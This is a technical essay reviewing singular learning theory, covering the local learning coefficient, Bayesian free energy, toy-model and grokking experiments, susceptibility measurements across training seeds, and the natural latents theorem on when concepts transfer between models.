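Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Statisticians call a model regular if different settings always give different probability distributions and every small change in the parameters measurably changes the distribution (formally, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere). They call all other models singular.

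Neural networks are singular, and not only because their units can be reordered or rescaled. For instance, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. The best settings of a network's weights therefore form lines, surfaces and more complicated shapes that can cross one another. The formulas of classical statistics don't apply because they assume a single best point at the bottom of a bowl.

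### Volume and the local learning coefficient

SLT measures how much room there is around a solution. Take a point w* in the space of weights where the loss has a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number m is the multiplicity. In the simplest cases m is 1 and the logarithm disappears. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the exponent with two of the three losses below, each with two weights.

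| Loss | Where the loss is zero | V(ε) shrinks like | LLC at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | A point | ε | 1 |
| w₁² | A line | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | Two crossing lines | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

For the bowl-shaped loss in the top row, the settings within ε of the minimum fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so halving the tolerance halves the area. For the loss in the bottom row, halving the tolerance removes only about 16 per cent of the area. A low LLC means good settings remain plentiful even under a strict tolerance. The LLC also measures simplicity, because it is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve a small error. A regular model with d parameters always has an LLC of d/2, and a singular model has an LLC of at most d/2.

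Nobody can measure such a volume directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by starting from the trained weights and taking many small, noisy gradient steps, with a pull back towards the start. They then calculate

estimated LLC = (n / log n) · (average loss along the way − loss at the start)

where n is the number of training samples. If the loss hardly rises when the weights wander, the estimate is low.

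### The free energy formula

Bayesian learning starts from a prior φ(w), which gives the plausibility of each setting of the weights before any data arrive. After n samples with average loss L(w), measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answers, the posterior density is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nL(w)). The posterior probability of a region U of weights is therefore proportional to

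Z(U) = ∫ φ(w) · exp(−nL(w)) dw, taken over U

and the region's free energy is F(U) = −log Z(U). The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

A rough argument gives the leading terms. Let L be the lowest loss in the region. Settings whose loss exceeds L by much less than 1/n keep nearly the full factor exp(−nL), and settings that exceed it by much more contribute almost nothing. The integral is thus about exp(−nL) times the volume V(1/n), which shrinks like n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives

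F ≈ nL + λ log n

Watanabe proved this formula for singular models under certain technical conditions, with corrections that grow no faster than log log n. For two regions A and B, subtracting one free energy from the other gives

log(odds of A over B) = n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

Regions of a single network's weight space compete on accuracy and simplicity. Accuracy counts in proportion to n, the number of training examples, and simplicity only in proportion to log n. Watanabe's followers call this competition internal model selection.

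### Two worked cases

Suppose solutions A and B have equal loss, but A's local learning coefficient is lower by 0.5. With n samples, the odds in favour of A are then n^0.5, which is 100 to 1 for 10,000 samples and 1,000 to 1 for a million. The prior matters much less. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) points out that the prior affects the odds only through the ratio of its densities at the two solutions, which stays constant as data accumulate.

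However, the losses have to be equal on the training samples themselves. Two networks that make different predictions can have the same expected loss but, by chance, different losses on a particular dataset. If the difference between their losses on a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.1, their total losses over a million samples will typically differ by about 100. That changes the odds by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which is far larger than the factor of 1,000. So the calculation works only if both solutions make the same predictions on the training data, as they do when both fit it perfectly.

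Now suppose that A costs 0.001 more loss per sample but has an LLC lower by 10. The log-odds are

10 log n − 0.001n

which stay positive as long as n / log n is below 10,000, or up to about 117,000 samples. The switch is abrupt. At 100,000 samples the posterior favours the simpler solution by nearly 4 million to 1, and at 130,000 it favours the more accurate one by about 200,000 to 1. The odds are closer than 10 to 1 only between about 114,000 and 119,000 samples. Outside that narrow window, two Bayesian learners choosing between these solutions would almost always agree.

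### From data to internal structure

The case for convergence follows from these formulas. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe a chain in which the data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the course of learning, and learning produces the network's internal structure. Two networks with the same architecture, trained on data from the same distribution, have the same loss landscape apart from sampling noise, so they also have the same candidate solutions with the same LLCs. If learning favours the solution with the lowest free energy, both networks should reach that solution or an equivalent one.

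Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They worry that training on limited data can favor a simpler, unintended solution even if the intended one fits the data better. They also think that similar computational structures in models of different sizes suggest that learned algorithms may reflect the world and not just one model, though they cite Chughtai and colleagues' results on group multiplication as a reason for doubt.

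### What the formula can't separate

Two regions with the same loss and the same LLC have equal posterior weight, apart from constants, however different their representations are. Some of these ties, such as those between networks that differ only in the order of their units, don't matter for convergence, but others matter a great deal.

Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables leaves the LLC unchanged. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, transforming the hidden layer and undoing the transformation in the next layer is such a change. Two of these networks with the same output can therefore have exactly the same LLC even when the CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.06. A prior that favours small weights makes some of these representations more probable than others, but this effect doesn't grow with the amount of data, so the posterior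 stays spread over many geometries even with unlimited data.

Networks that use different frequencies for modular addition can also have the same LLC and the same loss over the complete table of sums, because with a prime modulus, relabelling the numbers turns one frequency into another without changing either quantity. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect these networks' representations to match.

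Singular learning theory might still predict which family of algorithms networks learn. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem for networks that do modular addition with squared activations. The question is whether each neuron must use a single frequency in every perfect solution with the lowest local learning coefficient (LLC). The first interesting case, modulus 5 with nine hidden neurons, is small enough to try to solve with computer algebra. A proof would show that the simplest solutions, as measured by the LLC, must belong to the family of algorithms that researchers have found in trained networks. A counterexample would show that a solution can be just as simple by this measure but work differently.

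The LLC also depends on the architecture. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied two-layer networks that square their activations and learn modular addition. For modulus p and K hidden neurons, they derive a reference value for a typical solution of

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

as long as the network isn't too wide. In their experiments, the estimated LLC did grow linearly with both p and K, although networks of every width learned to add. They infer that a wide network's solution isn't simply a narrow network's solution with idle neurons added. But networks of different widths could still use the same algorithm, so comparing their LLCs is not a test of convergence.

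This reference value is close to half the number of weights, which is the LLC of a regular model. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the network has 162,816 weights, so a regular model of that size would have an LLC of 81,408. The formula gives 80,896. The value is lower because each neuron's weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output. A trained solution that uses fewer distinct neurons would have a lower LLC.

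### Pentagons and hexagons

The clearest test of internal model selection comes from a network small enough for researchers to calculate the LLCs. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network that compresses six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Only one of the six numbers is nonzero in any input, so the task has six features. The network can represent each feature as a direction in its two-dimensional hidden layer. In the solutions they studied most closely, these directions point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six features, while a pentagon represents only five.

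The local learning coefficient (LLC) of each solution is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. The network has 18 parameters, 12 in W and six in b. Rotating a hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions and an LLC of 8.5. In a pentagon, the ignored feature's two weights and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, so the LLC is 7. The pentagon has a lower LLC but a higher loss (0.069, compared with 0.048 for the hexagon), so the theory predicts pentagons on small datasets and hexagons on large ones.

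Chen and colleagues calculated that the switch should come at about 600 data points. They then sampled from the actual posterior, using ten datasets of each size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the formula can work with a few hundred data points, at least for a network with 18 parameters.

Gradient descent matched the theory only in part. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 samples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon, starting from a noisy four-sided arrangement. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the solutions they had classified, and the estimated local learning coefficient rose at each drop. But they never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon. They suggest that a barrier in the loss landscape may separate two solutions even after the posterior has switched from one to the other. They hypothesise that each jump during training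 corresponds to a switch in the posterior, which allows for switches that produce no jump.

Even two networks that both learn a pentagon may represent the features quite differently. One might arrange features A, B, C, D and E in that order around its pentagon, while the other arranges them in the order A, C, E, B, D. The features are interchangeable in this task, so the networks have equal losses and equal LLCs. But if both networks place the ignored feature at the centre, CKA and every canonical correlation between their hidden layers are 0.

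Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a related result from Carroll and co-workers, who trained Transformers to fit a line to examples given in the prompt. During training, the models first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC, then moved to one that had memorised the training tasks and had a higher estimated LLC. The posterior also moves from lower to higher LLC, but as the amount of data grows rather than the number of training steps.

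### Grokking

In grokking, a network moves from a memorising solution to a generalising one with nearly the same training loss, so the theory predicts that its LLC will fall. Cullen and colleagues tested this in networks learning addition modulo 53, using 100 seeds.

The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums climbed, while accuracy on the training sums hardly changed. Although the estimate uses only training data, it reflected a change that training accuracy did not. These results are averaged over 100 seeds, so they are decent evidence that the networks go through a similar change in complexity, but they don't show that the networks end with the same frequencies.

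It also doesn't establish that the LLC drives the change. The average curvature of the loss, a simpler measure, rose and fell with the LLC until the end of the transition, and the two diverged only afterwards. Cullen and colleagues' formulas don't explain the fall in the LLC either. For the memorising solution, they treat the incoming weights as frozen, which gives an LLC of at most about 27,000 for these networks, well below the reference value of 80,896 for the generalising solution. The two figures cover different sets of weights, so subtracting one from the other isn't valid. The evidence that the generalising solution is simpler comes from the measured LLC curve.

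### Choosing between two bracket rules

*Patterning*, by Wang and Murfet (2026), goes further by trying to change which solution networks learn. The task is to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested, like "(())", or incorrectly nested, like "))((". The training data leave out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network can get every training example right by either checking the nesting or just counting the brackets. Testing the network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a network that only counts will accept them.

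Wang and Murfet estimated each solution's susceptibility to each training string, meaning how its LLC would change if that string were given extra weight. They then made new strings of the kinds that seemed to affect one solution more than the other. "Almost nested" strings would be well formed without two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, with closing brackets ahead for more of the string. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them doesn't directly favour either rule.

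To check the effect, they recalculated the LLCs of 15 existing networks on each dataset. They also trained 100 new networks per dataset, combining ten seeds with ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Intended change | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | Raise the LLC of nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
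| With "almost equal" strings | Raise the LLC of counting | Fell for both, more for nesting | 0.497 |

On the original data, most networks learned to count but some learned to check the nesting, so the data and the architecture didn't determine which algorithm a network would learn. With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count, as predicted. The "almost equal" strings also shifted the results in the intended direction, but they did so by making the nesting algorithm simpler, while the aim was to make the counting algorithm more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that their calculation, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

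Strikingly, a modest change in the data led networks from every seed to learn the same rule, when they had previously split between rules. This is weaker evidence that the LLC is the cause, because adding strings changes the gradients at every step of training, which could steer networks towards counting regardless of how the volume around each solution changes. A stronger test would compare many datasets and check whether the gap between the LLCs predicts the share of networks that learn each rule.

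The same paper reports a similar experiment on induction in a language model with 3 million parameters. Wang and Murfet varied the weight given to tokens that continue a repeated pattern, and trained four seeds at each weight. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form when these tokens had no weight. With four times the usual weight, the heads formed sooner, and a network often had three instead of the usual one or two.

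### Gradient descent isn't Bayesian sampling

The most obvious objection is that nobody trains large networks by sampling from a posterior. Wang and Murfet call it a hypothesis that gradient descent finds the solutions favoured by the posterior, and Levine calls the question central and open. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but describes its connection to the stages seen in ordinary training as a conjecture.

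One reason to take the objection seriously is that the posterior doesn't depend on how a network is trained, while the solution that gradient descent finds does. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with various settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower estimated LLC and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss usually fell to nearly zero. So the data alone don't determine the final network's LLC. But these results suggest that noisier training favours simpler solutions, much as the posterior does.

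Researchers can avoid the objection by using the theory only to describe the solution that training has reached. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) does this by treating the neighbourhood of the trained weights as its own small Bayesian model. This is reasonable for studying a network's internals, but it does not explain why training reached that solution, as a theory of convergence must.

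A more direct reply is to show that noisy gradient descent drifts towards low LLCs. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies an idealised version in which the weights follow the gradient with equal random noise in every direction. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along two crossing lines. The LLC is 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, away from the crossing, and 1/4 on the line w₂ = 0. If the weights start on the line w₁ = 0, noise keeps moving w₁ slightly away from zero, and the slope in w₂, 4w₁²w₂³, then pushes w₂ towards zero. The weights drift to the crossing and end up confined to the line w₂ = 0, which has the lower LLC.

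For the general case, Larsson derives a candidate for the long-run motion, with the same pull towards lower LLCs, but doesn't prove that the process converges to it. The result also assumes a smoother loss than ReLU networks have and noise that is equal in every direction, which real gradient noise isn't. The most important limit for convergence between seeds is that the weights move only within a connected set of solutions, so this drift can't bring two runs together if they start in sets that don't touch.

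Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, consider solutions separated by a barrier. They use the same kind of idealised noise and calculate the average time it takes to cross from one set of perfect solutions to another. With a barrier of height h, noise of temperature T, d weights and a multiplicity of 1, the average time is

C · e^(h/T) · T^(λ − d/2)

where λ is the LLC of the starting set and C is a constant. If two such sets differ in LLC by 0.5 and T is 0.0001, the noise takes about 100 times as long to escape from the simpler one, apart from constants. This is the same preference that the posterior has, expressed as time. The barrier usually matters more, because raising it by 10T multiplies the time by about 22,000. Training may therefore end long before a network leaves the first set it reaches, as the persistence of Chen and colleagues' pentagons suggests.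 Wang and Zhu also point out that two separate sets may represent the same model, in which case crossing between them changes nothing that matters.

### Large networks and realistic sample sizes

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different objection in a forum post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Vaintrob accepts the Bayesian picture and Watanabe's theorem but doubts that the theorem describes real networks, even those that learn by Bayesian inference. The theorem applies when the number of parameters is fixed and the number of samples goes to infinity. With many parameters, the number of samples needed to guarantee the approximation could be exponentially large.

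Small changes to a model can also remove an exact singularity. For example, the loss w₁² + 0.000001w₂² has a single best point, so its LLC is 1. But with far fewer than a million samples, the second weight hardly affects the total loss, and the posterior behaves as if the LLC were 1/2. Almost any small imperfection in a singular model has this effect, so the strictly defined LLC describes the posterior only with more data than anyone has.

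Vaintrob gives two examples in which the theory's predictions fail. The first is modular addition trained on squared error, where an approximation called mean-field theory gives the free energy, and experiments support it. Mean-field theory treats each neuron's incoming weights as a random draw from a fixed distribution, and the leading term depends on that whole distribution rather than on the volume around any one singular point. The second is a network that learns to write a matrix as a product of two others. SLT's prediction requires some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, to be exactly zero and the rest to be well above zero. In matrices from trained networks, most of these values fall off gradually, with no gap. Vaintrob leaves out much of the mathematics for both examples, so they challenge the theory but do not disprove it.

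The challenge matters for Cullen and colleagues' grokking experiments because addition modulo 53 has only 2,809 possible problems, and their network has about 58 times as many weights. A formula for unlimited samples and a fixed number of weights can't be taken literally there. They therefore use the LLC to describe the landscape for a fixed dataset, without equating training time with sample size.

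Watanabe (2026) finds in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* that, in a three-layer network with a large but finite number of hidden units, training the weights into the hidden layer gives a smaller error on new data than leaving them fixed. Watanabe concludes that singularities play an essential role even in wide networks. This is some evidence against the idea that singularities stop mattering as networks grow, but it doesn't establish that the free energy formula is accurate at the sample sizes people use.

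A better defence of the experiments is that they don't depend on the limit. The posterior depends on the volume of weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, however that volume scales at smaller tolerances. Lau and colleagues' estimator samples the loss near the trained weights at a similar scale, so it can show that one solution has more volume around it than another even if its estimate isn't the true exponent. Vaintrob largely agrees, praising much of the experimental work but arguing that it belongs to a broader statistical physics of learning. On this view, an estimated LLC is a useful measurement of a trained network, but one can't simply insert it into the free energy formula to predict which solution a large network will learn.

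## Do measurements based on singular learning theory agree across seeds?

Measurements based on singular learning theory (SLT) seem to agree across seeds on the most common patterns in the training data, but the evidence is limited. The main comparison covers only four small language models and relies mostly on inspecting plots by eye. All four models arrange types of token similarly, although the attention heads responsible differ between models and one structure develops differently in some of them.

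### Susceptibilities

The local learning coefficient (LLC) summarises a whole network in one number, so two networks can have the same LLC and little else in common. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more detailed measurement, the susceptibility. It measures how one component of a network, such as an attention head, responds when the training data shift slightly towards a particular token in a particular context.

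Like the LLC estimate, a susceptibility estimate uses weights sampled near the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here L is the average loss, nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and γ sets how strongly it pulls the weights back towards w*. Let φ be the rise in average loss when only the component's weights move, and let ℓ be the loss on the chosen token. The susceptibility is

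χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

with the covariance taken over the sampled weights.

The formula describes the effect of a change in the data, but computing it doesn't require changing the data or retraining the network. If a small share h of the training data were replaced with the chosen token, the loss would become (1 − h)L + hℓ, and the sampling would shift towards weights that predict this token well. The average of φ would then change with h at a rate of −nβ · Cov(φ, ℓ − L), which is nβ times χ. The component's LLC estimate is nβ times the average of φ, so the susceptibility χ is also proportional to the rate at which that estimate would change.

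For an example of the sign, return to the induction head that predicts "Okafor" after a repeated "Professor". Suppose the sampler moves only this head's weights and draws three samples:

| Sample | Change in average loss | Change in loss on "Okafor" | Change in loss on "Smith" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | −1 |

The susceptibility is −0.06 for "Okafor" and +0.04 for "Smith". Damaging the head makes "Okafor" less likely, so the head was helping to predict it, which Baker and colleagues call expressing the token. The same damage makes "Smith" more likely, so the head was suppressing it. In practice, they first subtract each head's average susceptibility over all tokens, so the sign shows whether a token is above or below that average.

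### Strong and weak patterns in the data

One reason to expect agreement between seeds is that all the networks learn from the same patterns. Chen and Murfet (2025) define these patterns precisely in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They put the probability of every continuation after every context into a table, weight the contexts by frequency, and apply singular value decomposition, which splits the table into a sum of simple tables called modes. Each mode pairs a group of contexts with a group of continuations and has a strength. In an unweighted version computed from the Pile, a large collection of text, one mode pairs "to" with contexts such as "in response" and "in order".

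If a context is always followed by one token, and that token never appears anywhere else, the mode's strength is the square root of the context's probability. A context that makes up one in 10,000 of the data has a strength of 0.01, and one in a million has 0.001. Rare contexts can also combine. If 1,000 contexts, each with a probability of one in a million, all lead to the same token and nothing else does, the strength is about 0.03. (Chen and Murfet's formula for this case has an extra factor, the square root of the number of contexts. This must be a slip, since it allows strengths above 1, the largest possible value.)

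Chen and Murfet then ask what happens to an LLC estimate if one removes the weak modes from the data. Suppose that, throughout the region the sampler visits, the removal changes the gradient of the loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B. With a constant step size and enough data, the two estimates will very probably differ by at most about

nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB

where Q limits the steepness of the loss and M limits its curvature. The settings used for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters were nβ = 10 and γ = 300. If Q is 10 and M is 20, the bound is 10A + 20B.

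The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The theorem says roughly that if the network is nearly insensitive to the weak modes, the estimator will be too. It also requires M to be below 30 at these settings, while Chen and Murfet cite a value of 150 from a small image network for comparison. Still, it is plausible that a network of limited size cannot learn every rare pattern, and that estimates mostly reflect the strong ones. Raising β makes the estimates sensitive to weaker modes.

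The modes are properties of the data, so they are the same for every seed. If all the networks have learned the strong modes, we have a reason to expect their measurements to agree. That reason does not extend to the weak modes, and two networks could learn different rare patterns with little effect on their LLC estimates. Even for strong modes, the theorem does not guarantee agreement across seeds, because it compares two datasets for one network. Two networks can handle the same strong pattern in different ways. For example, some of Wang and Murfet's bracket networks counted brackets, while others checked the nesting.

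### Four seeds of a small transformer

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared susceptibilities across seeds. They trained four copies of a 3-million-parameter model, each with different starting weights and data order. The model has two layers of eight attention heads and no layers of ordinary neurons. They calculated each head's susceptibility for a large sample of tokens in context (260,000 in the seed they studied most closely), which gave each token a list of 16 numbers. They then plotted the tokens with UMAP, a program that draws high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions and tends to keep near neighbours together.

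Each network's tokens form a long, thin body that Wang and colleagues call a rainbow serpent. It runs from tokens that most heads express to tokens that most heads suppress. Repeated patterns, such as the second "Okafor", lie along one side, and word endings lie along the other. When Wang and colleagues coloured the tokens by type, the colours fell in much the same places for all four seeds. In the main seed, the tokens showed little of this order at step 900, and the full arrangement took shape only as the induction heads formed, so the network learns it during training.

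The heads that form this arrangement differ between networks. Earlier work had identified the heads involved in induction in each network using other methods. "0:4" below means head 4 in the first layer.

| Seed | Attends to the previous token | Attends to the current token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

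Seeds 1 and 4 have two induction heads, and seeds 2 and 3 have one. This is a real difference between the networks, although the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. In all four networks, the second principal component of the susceptibilities, computed separately for each layer, has large weights on the heads in this table. This is the best-supported cross-seed result because the heads were identified independently of the susceptibilities.

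The clearest difference between seeds is in the "spacing fin", a group of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens that follow other spacing tokens. The further out a token lies on the fin, the more spacing tokens tend to come before it, which suggests that the network is counting them. All four networks have a fin by the end of training. In seeds 1 and 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4, some of these tokens first separate from the main body during training. Wang and colleagues don't know why. They plotted every seed at the same four checkpoints, although the stages of training fall at slightly different steps in each, so they could have missed a brief separation in seeds 3 and 4.

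### One direction dominates

Wang and colleagues call the similarity between seeds astonishing, but they judge it mainly by eye and give no score for it. They support the plots with curves of average susceptibility for each token type, which have similar shapes across seeds. They also checked that the features they discuss remain when UMAP's settings change. But UMAP can distort large distances, and readers who know what to look for in the four plots will probably see it.

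A CKA score would also need careful interpretation, because nearly everything that would distinguish one network's organisation from another's lies in components that explain little of the variance. In seed 1, the first principal component explains 95.19 per cent of the variance and mostly records whether the heads as a whole express or suppress a token. CKA weights directions by their variance, so two networks with this distribution of variance would score above 0.999 even if they agreed only on the first component. The second component, which reflects induction, explains 2.62 per cent. The spacing fin appears only from the fourth component onwards, and those components together explain 1.6 per cent.

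### Clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) removed this dominant component before looking for structure. They calculated Pythia-14M's susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and linked each token to its nearest neighbours. They found 510 clusters, which are groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group. One contains left brackets after the name of a function, as in "p(n)", and another contains words such as "thus" and "therefore". Full stops used as decimal points and full stops that end a statement are in separate clusters.

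Their theory connects the clusters to Chen and Murfet's modes. A token's list of susceptibilities is, apart from a constant,

Σ (how strongly the token follows a mode) × (the network's response to that mode)

summed over pairs of context and continuation patterns. The first factor depends only on the data. Two seeds that respond to the same modes should therefore group the same tokens together, even if different heads produce the response. The formula doesn't say that they will respond to the same modes.

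Half of the clusters matched a feature found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Agreement between two different methods is good evidence that a cluster isn't a by-product of the sampling or the clustering algorithm, but it isn't evidence about whether another seed would have the same clusters. Both methods could also be picking up obvious properties of the text. Seven of the twelve regions that Gordon and colleagues label on their main plot contain only one token, such as the left bracket, and most methods would separate a left bracket from a comma.

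The unmatched half is also hard to interpret. Retrained SAEs often find different features, so many real patterns could be missing from any single SAE. The SAEs in this comparison were trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M, so a missing match could reflect a difference in method or in model.

The clusters from Pythia-14M stayed coherent in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. This result is more useful for judging convergence because the models learned from the same data and the test gives a numerical score, the share of links that leave a cluster. But the test starts from the small model's clusters, so it can't reveal patterns that only the larger models distinguish.

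### A test of the theory or a use of its tools?

These studies use tools from singular learning theory but don't test its account of which solution a network reaches. The covariance formula for susceptibilities would also hold if the loss had a bowl-shaped minimum with no singularity. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the large changes in their plots correspond to changes in the geometry of the loss, but they don't test this. Even perfect agreement between seeds would be compatible with any theory in which the data shape the network.

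It is also unclear what the sampling measures. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied LLC estimates for the 144 attention heads and neuron layers of Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task. At standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring variants of the trained solution. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the loss at a small radius matched a quadratic function to within 0.04 per cent in the median case. The estimate also kept growing as they raised the inverse temperature, whereas an estimate of the true LLC should level off.

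This supports Vaintrob's doubts about applying the exact theory to large networks, but it doesn't make the measurements useless. Changes in a component's curvature during training had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much removing the component affected the predictions. However, the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own effect with the median effect across the model. Most of the match therefore came from a trend that all the components share, much as one component dominates the susceptibilities. Ji and colleagues didn't measure susceptibilities, and the sampler may behave better in a model with 3 million parameters.

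At least one prediction based on susceptibilities has held up. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, a transformer learned to generate grids in which occupied squares form an unbroken path from bottom to top. The susceptibilities suggested that training on more of the sparser grids would speed up this learning, and it did when models were retrained that way. The retrained models were trained on different mixtures of data, so they can't show whether two seeds have the same susceptibilities. The error bars don't show this either, because they come from repeated sampling around one network.

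### What a quantitative comparison would need

Model size is no longer the main obstacle, since *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates susceptibilities in a reward model (a network that scores text) with 9 billion parameters. The nine released seeds of Pythia-14M that Rivière and Trott used are an obvious choice for a comparison across seeds, because each has 154 checkpoints.

One could calculate susceptibilities for the same tokens in all nine networks, remove the dominant component, and measure how many nearest neighbours each token keeps from one network to another. This mKNN score doesn't require matching heads between networks. The measurement should treat common and rare patterns separately, because the argument from modes gives a reason to expect agreement only on the strong modes. Repeating it at several values of β would help test whether seeds differ mainly in the rare patterns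 they learn, since in that case their agreement should fall as β rises.

The comparison also needs a measure of noise. Wang and colleagues estimated their susceptibilities from only four sampling chains and 100 draws, so two estimates for the same network will differ somewhat. Truong (2026) addresses a similar problem in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, using small transformers that learn addition modulo 97. Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps, continued training, and measured the effect on test loss, repeating this three times from each of 114 checkpoints. After 500 steps, repeated runs from one checkpoint differed far less than runs from different checkpoints, with a reliability of 0.93 out of 1. Truong points out that researchers studying susceptibilities haven't checked how repeatable their own measurements are in this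 way.

Truong's next experiment suggests that shared trends can look like agreement across seeds. Adding fifteen measurements of each network's weights, activations and gradients seemed to improve the matching of checkpoints across seeds by 16.1 per cent over using only the loss and the size of the weights. Truong then shuffled the measurements between runs, preserving only the part that the loss and weight size could predict. Thirty per cent of the shuffled versions did at least as well as the real one. A similar control for susceptibilities would shuffle tokens among contexts where the same token appears with a similar loss. If the shuffled tokens matched across seeds nearly as well as the real ones, the match would reflect which token is being predicted and how hard it is to predict, and perhaps little else.

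## When is a concept in one model guaranteed to exist in another?

Suppose two models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and their hidden variables explain everything the parts have in common. The models must then share any concept that can be learned from either part alone. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves this and shows that no weaker condition gives the same guarantee. However, a concept found in one model may be very hard to extract from the other, and real networks meet the theorem's conditions only roughly.

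Comparing networks trained from different seeds can show that those networks agree, but not that the next one will. The theorem addresses this by making no assumptions about weights or layers, so it applies to people and scientific theories as well as to networks. It concerns latent variables, or latents, which are unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain its observations, such as the bias of a coin. These are different from the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

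### Mediation and redundancy

Two agents, Alice and Bob, both observe X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂, but Alice explains the data with a latent variable A and Bob with a latent variable B. Alice wants to be sure that A is a function of B, whatever latent variable Bob uses.

Both latents have to mediate between the observations. This means that once one knows the latent, X₁ carries no further information about X₂:

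P(x₁, x₂ | A) = P(x₁ | A) · P(x₂ | A), and likewise for B

Alice's latent is also redundant if either observation is enough to work it out:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it meets both conditions. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. If two chunks of the gas each contain a great many molecules and are not too close together, either chunk gives almost the same estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

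A latent can fail by containing too little information or too much. Wentworth's earlier post *Natural Latents: The Math* gives an example of each. Whether the gas is above 100°C is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the chunks also share the exact temperature. The complete state of every molecule in one chunk does mediate, but it isn't redundant, because it can't be determined from the other chunk.

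Whether a concept is natural depends on the observations, so temperature isn't always natural. A commenter on *Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural* describes a room in which the temperature affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Given the temperature, neither observation helps predict the other, so the temperature mediates between them. But neither is enough to determine whether the room is at 9 degrees or 11. If Bob's only latent is whether the mirror is foggy, that latent also mediates, but Alice can't recover the temperature from it.

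### Why the two conditions are enough, and why nothing weaker is

The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Fix any value b of Bob's latent. Since B mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent given b, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But both of these equal A. If p is the probability that A has some value v given b, then

p = P(f₁(X₁) = v and f₂(X₂) = v | b) = p · p

so p is either 0 or 1. Given b, Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value, which means that A is a function of B.

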